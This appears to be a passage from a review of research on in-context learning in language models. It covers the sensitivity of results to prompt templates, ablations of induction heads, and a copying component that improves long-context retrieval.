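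Accuracy also depends on the prompt. It varied widely across the 20 templates that Veitsman and colleagues tried for retrieval. The best templates usually stated the rule in mathematical notation and worked through an example, while those with examples alone did worst. Instruction-tuned models tended to write a program that solved the task unless the prompt told them not to. A low score may therefore mean that the prompt failed to bring out an ability the model has. Unlike an impossibility theorem, which covers every input format that meets its assumptions, a failed prompt is evidence only about that prompt and others like it.

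Training matched models removes some of these ambiguities. In *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025), the researchers trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion weights on four different mixtures of data, using the same amount of computation for each. They then disabled the 2 percent of heads in each layer that looked most like induction heads, and compared the loss with the loss after disabling an equal number of random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares standard models with models that gain layers during training and models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both variants relied more on induction heads than the standard models did. A model's dependence on a constructed mechanism can therefore change with the architecture and training schedule, even when the standard model can express it.

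Godey and Artzi trained pairs of models with 135 million to 1.7 billion weights on the same data with the same settings, and added a copying component to one model in each pair. The component uses attention to select earlier positions and gives probability directly to the tokens there, bypassing the ordinary output layer. In a test that hid a seven-digit number in up to 64,000 tokens of filler, the component raised average accuracy from 49.7 to 54.8 percent for models with full attention, and from 14.3 to 99.4 percent for models whose ordinary layers could attend only to the last 256 tokens. The models with the copying component also relied on fewer induction heads, so the number of induction heads is not a reliable measure of how well a model copies.
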